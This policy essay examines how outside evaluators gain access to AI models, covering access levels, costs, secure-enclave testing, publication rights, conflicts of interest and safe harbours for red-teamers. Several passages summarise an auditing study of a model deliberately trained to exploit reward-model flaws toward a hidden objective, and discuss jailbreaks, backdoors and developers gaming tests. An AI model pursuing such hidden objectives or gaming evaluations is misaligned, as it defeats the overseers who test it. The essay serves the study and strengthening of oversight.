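Access to training data helps testers tell reasoning from memory. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4, which could draw a unicorn by writing code in a graphics language. People have posted many animal drawings in that language online, and GPT-4's training data may have included them, so the result may be less impressive than it looks. Testers need to be able to search the data to find out how much the model had to work out for itself.

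In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of such access in a contest at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. To do this, they invented 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing these faults. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the model and its training data, and all three discovered the aim after finding the documents. The fourth could use only an API and did not succeed.

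Marks and colleagues caution that four teams of varying size and experience are too few for firm comparisons. They also say the contest may have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because a small set of documents stated the invented facts outright. A real model might learn an unwanted behavior from thousands of scattered examples, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

Internal test results help outsiders judge whether their own findings are typical. OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict the company's internal results. This was some help, but a full report would also have shown how OpenAI ran its tests and whether the safeguards were on. A low score for dangerous knowledge means little if a filter blocked the answers. Details of the filters also let testers concentrate on likely gaps instead of probing at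 random.

### What researchers said they needed

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager examined 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed twelve researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 used only models that the authors' own organisation had built. Of the 18 by academics, ten used only open models. The sample probably overstates how common inside access was, because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The interviews were also needed because published papers can't show which experiments researchers gave up for lack of access.

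The access researchers needed differed by field. Inputs and outputs were often enough for evaluations, but almost three quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning. Robustness research, which tests how models cope with attacks or unfamiliar inputs, relied more on fine-tuning and token probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model works inside, needed the most access, and one told the interviewers that "you'd need everything".

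Eight of the twelve complained about missing information. In one published experiment, researchers left out a comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, because they couldn't tell whether the two had started from the same model. Without knowing that, they couldn't have attributed any difference to the instruction training. OpenAI could have answered the question in one sentence, without giving them deeper access to either model.

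Bucknall and Trager left activations and weights out of their proposed research API because these were sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. That was reasonable in 2023. The later experiments strengthen the case for fine-tuning and probabilities, which the proposal included, but the evidence on the value of activations is more mixed.

### Time, and a version that stays the same

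Charnock and colleagues consider access periods ranging from none before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. In three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. With longer access, they can write tests for the particular model and run them often enough to get precise results. But a long test may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the public gets something different from what the outsiders tested.

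Researchers who want to repeat a study need the same version of the model to stay available long after the original study ends. Suppose one team finds that a model passes 700 of 1,000 tests, and a month later another team gets 600 on the same tests. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. If both teams used the same version and settings, they can compare procedures and look for the mistake. If the developer updated the model in between, the update may account for the whole difference, and nobody can tell whether the first result was right. This is the problem with the retired versions of GPT-3.5 mentioned earlier. New hidden instructions or filters can also change the results, even if the weights stay the same.

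Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an arbitrary label, so that researchers could tell whether two results concern the same version without learning anything about its design. They note that a developer might have a reason to swap versions between a safety test and the release, since the version that does best in the test may not sell best. Labels would make a swap harder to hide, provided the developer applied them honestly.

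Stable access also makes it harder to publish a lucky result. A developer that runs a test five times can report the highest score, but outsiders who can run the same version will notice if they keep getting lower scores.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine model access, information and time, and relate them to the EU's code of practice for AI developers. Each level includes what the previous one offers.

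| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and a switch for filters | Minimal, but with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates; models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling and filter responses | Adds run settings and detailed descriptions of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in ability |
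| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, custom loss functions and full access to filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability; releases that depend on the test results; cases where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets |

Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 testers as having minimal time, too little to design new tests, but they list 20 business days for both AL1 and AL2. A developer that promised only "AL1" could therefore mean quite different lengths of access, and would do better to state the number of days. Developers can also mix levels, for instance by giving log-probabilities but little information about training.

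A harder problem is that the right level depends on how dangerous the model is, which is partly what outside testers are supposed to find out. A developer that wrongly considers its model low-risk will offer AL1, where testers are most likely to miss the danger. One solution would be to start at AL2 when in doubt and agree in advance which results would lead to AL3. Charnock and colleagues think developers can already offer AL2, since an API and confidentiality agreements can deal with most of the security risk.

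### Testing whether an image generator understands word order

The levels help to show how little access resolving the dispute over Imagen required, though they weren't written with image generators in mind. A researcher could write 200 pairs of captions such as "a cat riding a robot" and "a robot riding a cat", and generate ten pictures for each caption. People who didn't know which caption had produced a picture would then decide which of the two it matched, if either.

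A generator that ignored word order would draw the same mix of pictures for both captions. No picture can be right for both, so its success rates on the two could total at most 100%, an average of 50%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the average would be at most about seven percentage points, so an average of 60% would be good evidence that word order made a difference. An average of 95% would show that the generator nearly always got the order right. Alexander's five prompts were too few to tell these results apart.

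This test needs 4,000 pictures from one fixed version, with known settings and every output included. At ten seconds a picture, that would take about eleven hours. The researcher would not need a helpful-only version, and could avoid Imagen's filter by leaving people out of the captions. The test needs less access than AL1, and an ordinary API account would be enough if the developer kept the version stable.

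Deeper access would add some useful details. A supervised search of the training data would show whether the generator had been trained on pictures of cats riding robots. Grey-box access to the model's noise-prediction errors would let the researcher run Winoground by the method Li and colleagues later published, without paying people to judge pictures. The researcher would need white-box access only to explain a failure, for example by tracing whether the model lost the word order when processing the caption or when generating the picture.

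## What outside access costs and who pays

The word-order test would cost a developer very little, because the researcher could buy the 4,000 pictures like any other customer. Costs rise when researchers want free use, an unreleased model or a view of a model's inner workings. The developer then has to protect its secrets, assign staff, supply computing power and perhaps postpone a release. Researchers have costs too, some of them caused by the developer's precautions.

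### What a developer risks by opening its model

The weights are the most valuable thing a developer could lose, but testers can learn useful secrets without copying the weights. For instance, they may be able to work out some of a model's internal dimensions from token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues add that testers who know how a filter works could help others evade it. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

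A taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to map these dangers. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, some from AI companies. Google funded the project. The table lists the taskforce's seven categories of risk and the kinds of access for which it rates each one high.

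| Risk | What goes wrong | Access rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's outputs | Reading the model's internals |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Training data |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor | Changing the internals |
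| Jailbreak | Someone gets around the safeguards | Sending prompts; changing the internals |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaks secrets by mistake | Reading the internals; training data; test data and results |
| Credential compromise | An intruder steals a tester's password or key | Computing infrastructure |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the test and someone exploits it | Changing the internals; connected tools; computing infrastructure |

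The report's summary lists six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows. This table omits the configuration row, which covers hidden instructions and settings and has no high ratings. The matrix also has a column for weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm. The taskforce treats weaponisation as an outcome of the other risks and rates it high only for testers who can change the model's internals.

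A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely, so a developer can't use the ratings to estimate its expected losses. Few companies disclose such incidents, and most of the examples in the report didn't involve outside testers. The closest case dates from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But structured access avoids handing over the weights.

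Seven of the matrix's thirteen high ratings concern accidents, stolen credentials and access that nobody revoked. Any company that hires contractors faces these problems, and familiar remedies exist, such as accounts that expire automatically.

The four high ratings for changing a model's internals are harder to deal with because this row includes fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues think developers can already offer. The ratings and this view are both reasonable if the tester fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards. The altered model then can't reach customers, although a dishonest tester could still misuse it during the test.

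Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard, such as hardware security keys and restricted test environments. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the contracts and for most procedures, including security training and closing accounts when the work ends. The evaluator is not solely responsible for any safeguard. Their list of safeguards has no entry for model manipulation, despite its high rating in the matrix.

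Google's funding is a reason to check whether the report exaggerates the dangers, since a developer may benefit if access looks risky. But the taskforce argues against blanket restrictions and wants more outside testing. A bigger weakness is that the matrix rates only the risks of granting access. Refusing access is also risky, because the developer may release a model with a danger that outsiders would have found.

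### Why evaluators keep their questions secret

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When a test runs through a developer's API, the developer can read and record the questions. These may end up in the training data of its next model, which could then score well by remembering the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

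Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict by listing what each side needs to know and what it wants to hide. A privacy problem arises when one side needs to know something the other wants to hide, and the problem is mutual when this happens in both directions. For example, an evaluator may need to inspect activations that the developer wants to hide, while the developer wants to watch the test for misuse and would see questions the evaluator wants to keep secret.

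Some questions, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. A developer that knows how an evaluator will score a test can aim for a good score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests from data such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it wouldn't need a way to detect the test.

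Some developers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but evaluators can't easily verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Other evaluators have little power to insist on better terms, because most tests are voluntary and the developer can withdraw.

However, evaluators who keep their methods secret from the developer may find less. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of that help by telling evaluators more about the model. This works when the developer knows what will be relevant, but evaluators may still spend days rediscovering something an employee could have told them.

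### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. It also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key. Trask and colleagues use an enclave to run a test as follows:

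1. The developer or the evaluator rents the enclave and starts it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of its software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software, and compares it with the expected one.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that runs the test.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out confidential parts if a program confirms that these parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
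5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they have agreed on.

The side that rents the enclave pays for it and can switch it off, but gets no other privileges.

In a pilot described in November 2026, the nonprofit AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions no model had seen, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only the old GPT-2 model and five rows of test data, and had revealed the model's design to the evaluator. The new pilot was an advance on that trial, though most of the people who reported it work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the software.

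The pilot didn't fully protect the evaluators from Google. Rewriting all of Google's code with open components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it couldn't inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report about its software. An enclave is trustworthy only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together to break into it, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. An independent cloud provider would make the guarantee more convincing, but Google would then have to trust that provider's computers with its weights.

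The method is also easier to use for a fixed benchmark than for open-ended testing, because a researcher who sees a surprising answer and wants to write a new test must first get the developer to approve the code. The pilot's model was small enough to run on a single processor, but the largest models need many linked processors. The developer also can't watch for misuse, because it can't see the prompts.

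Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the bottleneck, rather than computing power. They put the extra computing at less than 5%, a figure from Nvidia, which makes the processor. Commercial services are making the technology more routine. Microsoft already runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model and its hidden instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

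Other tools are less developed. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. It could show that a certain model produced a certain score while keeping the weights secret, but in the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, the developer could see the whole test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would hide each side's secrets and could prove that a developer had run certain tests regularly during training. A trusted intermediary who saw everything would need no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control.

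Another option is for evaluators to work inside the developer. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that this can give them deeper access under stronger security controls.

### Staff time, computing and delay

Someone at the developer has to set up these safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the few employees who know how may not have time. Ordinary support also takes time, because a researcher whose account stops working or whose results look wrong needs an answer from someone who knows the system.

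Computing is easier to price. In April 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, according to Towards AI's *GPT-5.5 Moves Codex Into Real Work*. Giving researchers credit usually costs a developer less than the credit's face value, because the list price includes a profit. But if all the developer's processors are busy, free use may displace a paying customer, and the developer then loses the full price.

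Delay is a cost only for unreleased models, but it could be the largest one. Suppose the developer's own final checks take 15 business days and outsiders need 20. If both start on the same day, the outsiders delay the release by a week. If the model would bring in an extra $1 million a day, the delay postpones $7 million in sales. The developer could avoid this by letting the outsiders start a week earlier, on a less finished version.

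### What outsiders pay

The price of a test depends mainly on how much the model has to write. At GPT-5.5's April prices, the costs of three kinds of test would be roughly these:

| Test | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 1,000 questions, ten tries each; 500 tokens in and 1,000 out per try | $325 |
| Computer tasks | 100 tasks, ten tries each; 100,000 tokens out per try, and 2 million tokens reread at the discount price of $0.50 per million | $4,000 |
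| Search for rare behaviour | 3 million answers of 500 tokens, counting output only | $45,000 |

The usual $1,000 research grant would cover the first test three times over, but only a quarter of the second. The third test is about the size of Angell and colleagues' experiment.

Researchers inside the companies have far larger budgets. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a researcher would use up a $1,000 grant in less than half a day and would use about $600,000 worth of AI in 250 working days.

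The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its researchers use AI agents for much of their work, not only for testing models. But outside researchers could use agents the same way if they could afford to. The gap may also be growing quickly, because agent use among OpenAI's researchers has grown while the standard grant has stayed the same. Emberson estimated that recent growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

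For many outsiders, labour costs more than model usage. A three-month study takes far more than $1,000 of a scientist's time, which API credits don't cover. An evaluator that wants deeper access also has to negotiate a contract, often with a company that has many more lawyers. If the talks fail, the evaluator has spent money on negotiating without getting that access.

Evaluators also pay for security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and systematically probed its public systems in May. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. The thieves used the key to spend $600,000 of credits, as much as 600 standard research grants. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that METR was not paying for the credits. Nobody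 noticed the theft for weeks. The key worked only for public models, but the same carelessness with a key to an unreleased model could be much more serious.

A developer therefore has good reason to ask evaluators for proof of their security. Hurel and colleagues suggest a mandatory security assessment before access begins. But an audit costs a three-person group nearly as much as it costs a group of fifty, so strict requirements may exclude small evaluators unless the developer or a public body shares the cost. If the developer pays, that raises a question about the evaluator's independence.

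### A budget for one quarter

A rough calculation shows how these costs add up for a simple programme that gives researchers credit to use public models. Suppose the developer receives 100 applications in a quarter and spends four hours reviewing each. It accepts 20 projects, gives each $1,000 in credit and spends ten hours supporting it. An hour of staff time costs $150, including benefits and office space. All these figures except the $1,000 credit are assumptions.

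| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 100 × 4 hours × $150 | $60,000 |
| Support | 20 × 10 hours × $150 | $30,000 |
| Computing, at list prices | 20 × $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | | $110,000 |

The programme takes 600 hours of work, a little more than one full-time employee can do in a quarter. More than half the money goes on assessing applicants, including the 80 whom the developer turns down.

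The next table shows what happens to the total if one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| Grants of $2,000 | $130,000 |
| 20 hours of support per project | $140,000 |
| 8 hours of review per application | $170,000 |
| Staff time at $300 an hour | $200,000 |
| 100 hours of support per project | $380,000 |
| Grants of $50,000 | $1,090,000 |
| 6,000 applications | $3,650,000 |

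Doubling the price of staff time raises the total more than doubling any other assumption, because it applies to both review and support. But the number of applications can vary by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic receives thousands a month, so 6,000 a quarter is realistic for a well-known developer. Reviewing them at a more realistic five minutes each would cost $75,000.

Running a public benchmark in-house is cheaper. If an employee needs 16 hours to set up the question-and-answer test above and check the results, the labour costs $2,400 and the whole run costs $2,725, about half the $5,500 that the programme spends on each accepted project. But forty such runs would cost as much as the entire programme.

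The same method gives a rough price for the test Thrush offered to help Google run. Imagen would generate ten pictures for each of Winoground's 800 captions. Suppose each picture costs four cents, three people each spend ten seconds judging every picture at $20 an hour, and an engineer works on the test for 40 hours. The total is about $7,650, mostly for the engineer. Expense is not a convincing reason for Google to have ignored the offer, though it may have had others.

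### Whether staff time is the real limit

Money is not a serious obstacle to a basic programme. Its $110,000 budget is less than the $144,000 of AI, at list prices, that the median OpenAI researcher uses in 60 working days. A developer that says it lacks the capacity must therefore mostly mean that it lacks staff.

Charnock and colleagues think it would help if developers and evaluators followed a shared standard instead of negotiating every condition each time, and if each developer appointed a liaison to coordinate the work. One such standard, AEF-1, already sets minimum conditions for outside tests. The evidence for a liaison comes from other industries, so it is uncertain how much time one would save an AI developer.

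If a half-hour screening of each of the 100 applications rules out 70, and only the other 30 get the full four-hour review, reviewing takes 170 hours instead of 400. If standard terms and good instructions also halve the time needed for support, the programme takes 270 hours instead of 600. A single liaison could do all of it with more than a month to spare, so a lack of capacity would be a poor reason for refusing ordinary access.

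Staff time is a better reason for limiting deep access. If each of the 20 projects needs 100 hours from security engineers and lawyers, support alone takes 2,000 hours. Even half that would be 1,000 hours of work that a liaison can't do, and the same engineers may be busy securing the next release. In the enclave pilot, too, the technology added little computing, but people still had to agree on contracts and read code. Some of that work probably won't need repeating, since the next evaluator can start from the same contract and from code that others have already checked. Developers could show how quickly the workload falls by publishing the staff hours each test takes.

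## Rules of conduct for outside evaluators

Before an evaluator gets deep access, its lawyers and the developer's usually have to agree on what it may see, what it must keep secret and what it may publish. These terms also matter to readers of the results, because a report of no serious faults is much less reassuring if the developer could have blocked the publication of a bad result.

### Secrecy and the right to publish

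OpenAI has its outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts. The agreements protect the company's designs and plans, and make it willing to share more. Some assessors have read a model's chain of thought or used versions with fewer safeguards.

Evaluators that work with competing developers need their own confidentiality rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or who made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes it less likely that METR's staff will carry one company's know-how to another.

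OpenAI's contracts also allow assessors to use their work for non-commercial research, but require the company's written approval before publication. OpenAI says it checks for confidential material and factual errors. The contract extracts don't limit the company to those grounds, and a check for factual errors can extend to disagreements about what a test showed.

The extracts also make a model's outputs confidential if the public can't use that version on the planned publication date. If an evaluator finds a fault in an April checkpoint and OpenAI releases a later version in May, the April results stay confidential unless OpenAI agrees to publication, even though they may explain a fault that customers now face. One extract ends this confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but OpenAI may have retired the model by then. The contract's terms are confidential too, so an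 evaluator can't freely tell readers what it signed, though OpenAI has, to its credit, published some of them.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology, gives developers less control. It shows them its report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm and tells readers whether the cuts affect its conclusions.

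METR made a similar arrangement for a May 2026 report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. This is a reasonable compromise, though a company could still withhold the evidence that would convince a sceptic of a harsh conclusion.

OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review. It doesn't say how often it has refused approval or asked for changes, though it could publish those numbers without giving away secrets.

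### Time to fix a fault

People who find a security hole in ordinary software usually tell its maker privately and wait before publishing. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such holes, normally gives makers 90 days to fix them. The delay protects users from attackers who would read the report, and the deadline stops the maker from putting off the repair forever.

Training an AI model to refuse one harmful request may not stop it from answering a reworded version, or may make it refuse harmless requests. The evaluator therefore needs access again after the fix. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that the company answer each finding with a correction or a reasoned objection. The evaluator would then retest the system and check whether the correction had caused new faults.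 Unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record.

A waiting period makes less sense when the finding would not help an attacker. If a chatbot often gets the dose of a common medicine wrong, for example, patients should know at once.

### What the evaluator could not test

Readers can't interpret a finding of no problems without knowing how thoroughly the evaluator was able to test the model. SecureBio discloses which model versions it could access and for how long, and says publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for such statements, in which auditors explain their choices and the audit's limitations and assumptions.

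Statements about an evaluation's limits are most useful when they are specific. "Our access was limited" could describe almost any evaluation. An evaluator that saw no harmful answers in 1,000 tries could write that it might easily have missed harmful answers that occur less than about once in 330 tries, and that the filters were on throughout. Such a statement reveals no trade secrets, but it may embarrass a developer that allowed only four days of testing. A developer with the right to review a report should therefore not be allowed to remove it.

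### AEF-1 and the industry's account

Evaluators have tried to turn these norms into a common standard. Stosz and colleagues published AEF-1 in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio, AVERI and RAND. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the main ones:

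- enough access to the model, which means at least open-ended queries and ideally its internals as well
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- freedom to decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results

According to SecureBio, the standard also covers conflicts of interest, the description of methods and the protection of sensitive information. Kalkar and colleagues say that people should not take part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being tested.

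The word "enough" leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator limited to open-ended queries has black-box access, so it could meet the minimum and still miss knowledge that fine-tuning would have recovered, as in the experiments by Che and colleagues. But requiring white-box access would have ruled out every outside test of a closed model up to January 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes members' practices and doesn't prescribe rules. It distinguishes assessments by purpose. An outsider may confirm the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test in which the model fell just short of a danger threshold. An outsider may also test a safety claim by different methods, such as attacking the safeguards. Or the developer may bring in expertise it lacks,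 as when biosecurity specialists design tests for the company's internal use.

The Forum and the evaluators both want assessors to exercise independent judgement, document their methods, admit uncertainty and protect secrets. They disagree mostly where the evaluator's interests conflict with the developer's.

| Matter | Frontier Model Forum | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Only the minimum information necessary | A version as close as possible to the released one; also requests one without safeguards |
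| Methods | The developer's or the assessor's, depending on the purpose | The evaluator decides |
| Publication | No rule on who may publish | The evaluator's own report or statement, where disclosure is appropriate |
| Cuts to the report | No rule on who decides | Dangerous material and protected intellectual property, never bad results as such |
| Payment | Calls for sustainable funding; no rule on disclosure | Always disclosed; never depends on the results |

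Giving outsiders only what they need is a sensible, ordinary security rule, but someone has to decide what they need, and the Forum largely leaves the depth and timing of an assessment to the developer. It also accepts open-ended assessments by a company's own staff if they are independent enough of the teams they examine. These internal assessments may be good practice, but they give outsiders nothing to check.

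Deep access and a well-publicised report help evaluators attract donors and staff, so they may ask for more access than a test requires. A developer should be able to challenge a request, but under AEF-1 the evaluator can at least tell readers what it was refused.

### Payment and future access

Evaluators disagree about taking developers' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or API credit, and says payment never depends on the results. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should get fair pay for their work. SecureBio accepts money from companies for some assessments but not others. METR takes no money from companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access.

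Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, the evaluator still hopes for another contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of mortgages. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient.

A developer that shops around for evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. If a model has a dangerous fault and each of three evaluators independently has a 30% chance of missing it, the developer has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report, and it can then publish only the clean ones. Announcing each assessment when it begins would let the public see if any reports were missing.

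An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. METR can find another donor, but only OpenAI can let it test OpenAI's next model, so METR has the same reason to be lenient with the company as a researcher who hopes for another favour. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but a company's credits as only partly under its control, because the company can withdraw them. In their study of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa, projects that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partly independent. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and continue a test, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a finding.

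Evaluators can declare financial ties more easily than friendships or shared opinions. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and company researchers often move in the same circles and worry about the same risks. A conflict-of-interest form may not show that everyone on a team has overlooked the same problem.

### What financial auditing suggests

American listed companies pay their own auditors, so the auditors are not completely financially independent of them. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had also sold it consulting services, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. A separate board, funded by a compulsory levy on companies and brokers, inspects the auditors' work. Listed companies are also required to have an audit, so they can't skip it to avoid a bad result.

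Voluntary AI evaluations mostly lack these protections. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. This would affect the kind of work the Frontier Model Forum describes. For example, a firm that helped a developer design its biology tests would be judging its own work if the developer later asked it to assess those tests.

Kalkar and colleagues would also go further than financial auditing does, by having companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest or the wrong qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a fund that the Frontier Model Forum could start with its founding members' money. That would be quicker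 to set up because it needs no law, but companies that pay voluntarily can stop. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has this weakness. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

Some of the best evidence for such a fund comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. A chimney's emissions are also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether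 a model is dangerous.

An evaluator paid by a developer can still produce useful evidence, particularly if it controls its own report and others can repeat the tests. Disclosing the payment is necessary but doesn't correct a bias. Readers who learn that the developer paid $200,000 still don't know whether the report would have been harsher without the payment.

### Testing a public product without an agreement

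Most outside researchers open an account and accept the terms of service rather than negotiate a contract. These terms commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, but testing those safeguards requires trying to get around them. The developer may then close the researcher's account or, in a serious case, threaten to sue.

In January 2024 Marcus and Reid Southen, an artist who works on films, reported that Midjourney's image generator would reproduce recognisable film characters and scenes. They wrote that the company had banned Southen after he published his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account. A ban in the middle of a longer study could leave a researcher without the version and settings needed to finish it. It is not known how many people never start such a study because they fear a ban.

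Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people who evaluate its system in good faith and in the public interest, provided they follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for this research. The developer should not be the only judge of good faith, because it could then deny protection to researchers whose results embarrass it.

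A criminal caught using a chatbot to write malicious software could claim to be doing research, and a company whose automatic filters check only the prompts would have difficulty telling the two apart. This is a good reason to let the company suspend an account while someone investigates, but not to leave the final decision to the company. A researcher could make the investigation easier by registering a plan beforehand with a university or another trusted organisation. Asking permission first seems a fair requirement for the most dangerous tests, such as those involving biological weapons.

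Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic also had promises of protection in 2024, but kept "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Anthropic's labels on approved researchers' accounts work something like a technical safe harbour, but they don't protect someone who finds a fault before contacting the company.

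These promises leave other gaps. A safe harbour limited to security or safety research might not have covered Southen, whose subject was copyright. A developer also can't promise that a film studio won't sue or that a prosecutor won't pursue a case. Its permission would still help a researcher accused of using the system without authorisation.

### Reporting flaws

Protection from a ban doesn't ensure that anyone acts on what a researcher finds. Companies have long paid for reports of security holes, but someone who finds that a model gives worse advice in Tamil than in English may not know where to send the evidence. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by 34 specialists in computing, law and other fields, proposes a system for reporting all kinds of flaws. Longpre and Appel (2025) describe the case for it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

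A researcher would fill in a standard report that lets the developer reproduce the problem and judge how urgent it is. For the Tamil example, the report would give the model version, the prompts, the settings and the number of bad answers in each language. The developer would run a disclosure programme that accepted reports of other flaws as well as security holes and protected people who followed its rules. A coordinating centre would pass reports to everyone else who might be affected.

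Coordinating disclosure is especially valuable for AI because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's model. If a researcher finds a prompt that works on five companies' models, tells only one of the companies and publishes after 90 days, the other four learn of it on the same day as attackers. A coordinating centre could warn all five at the start, though each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

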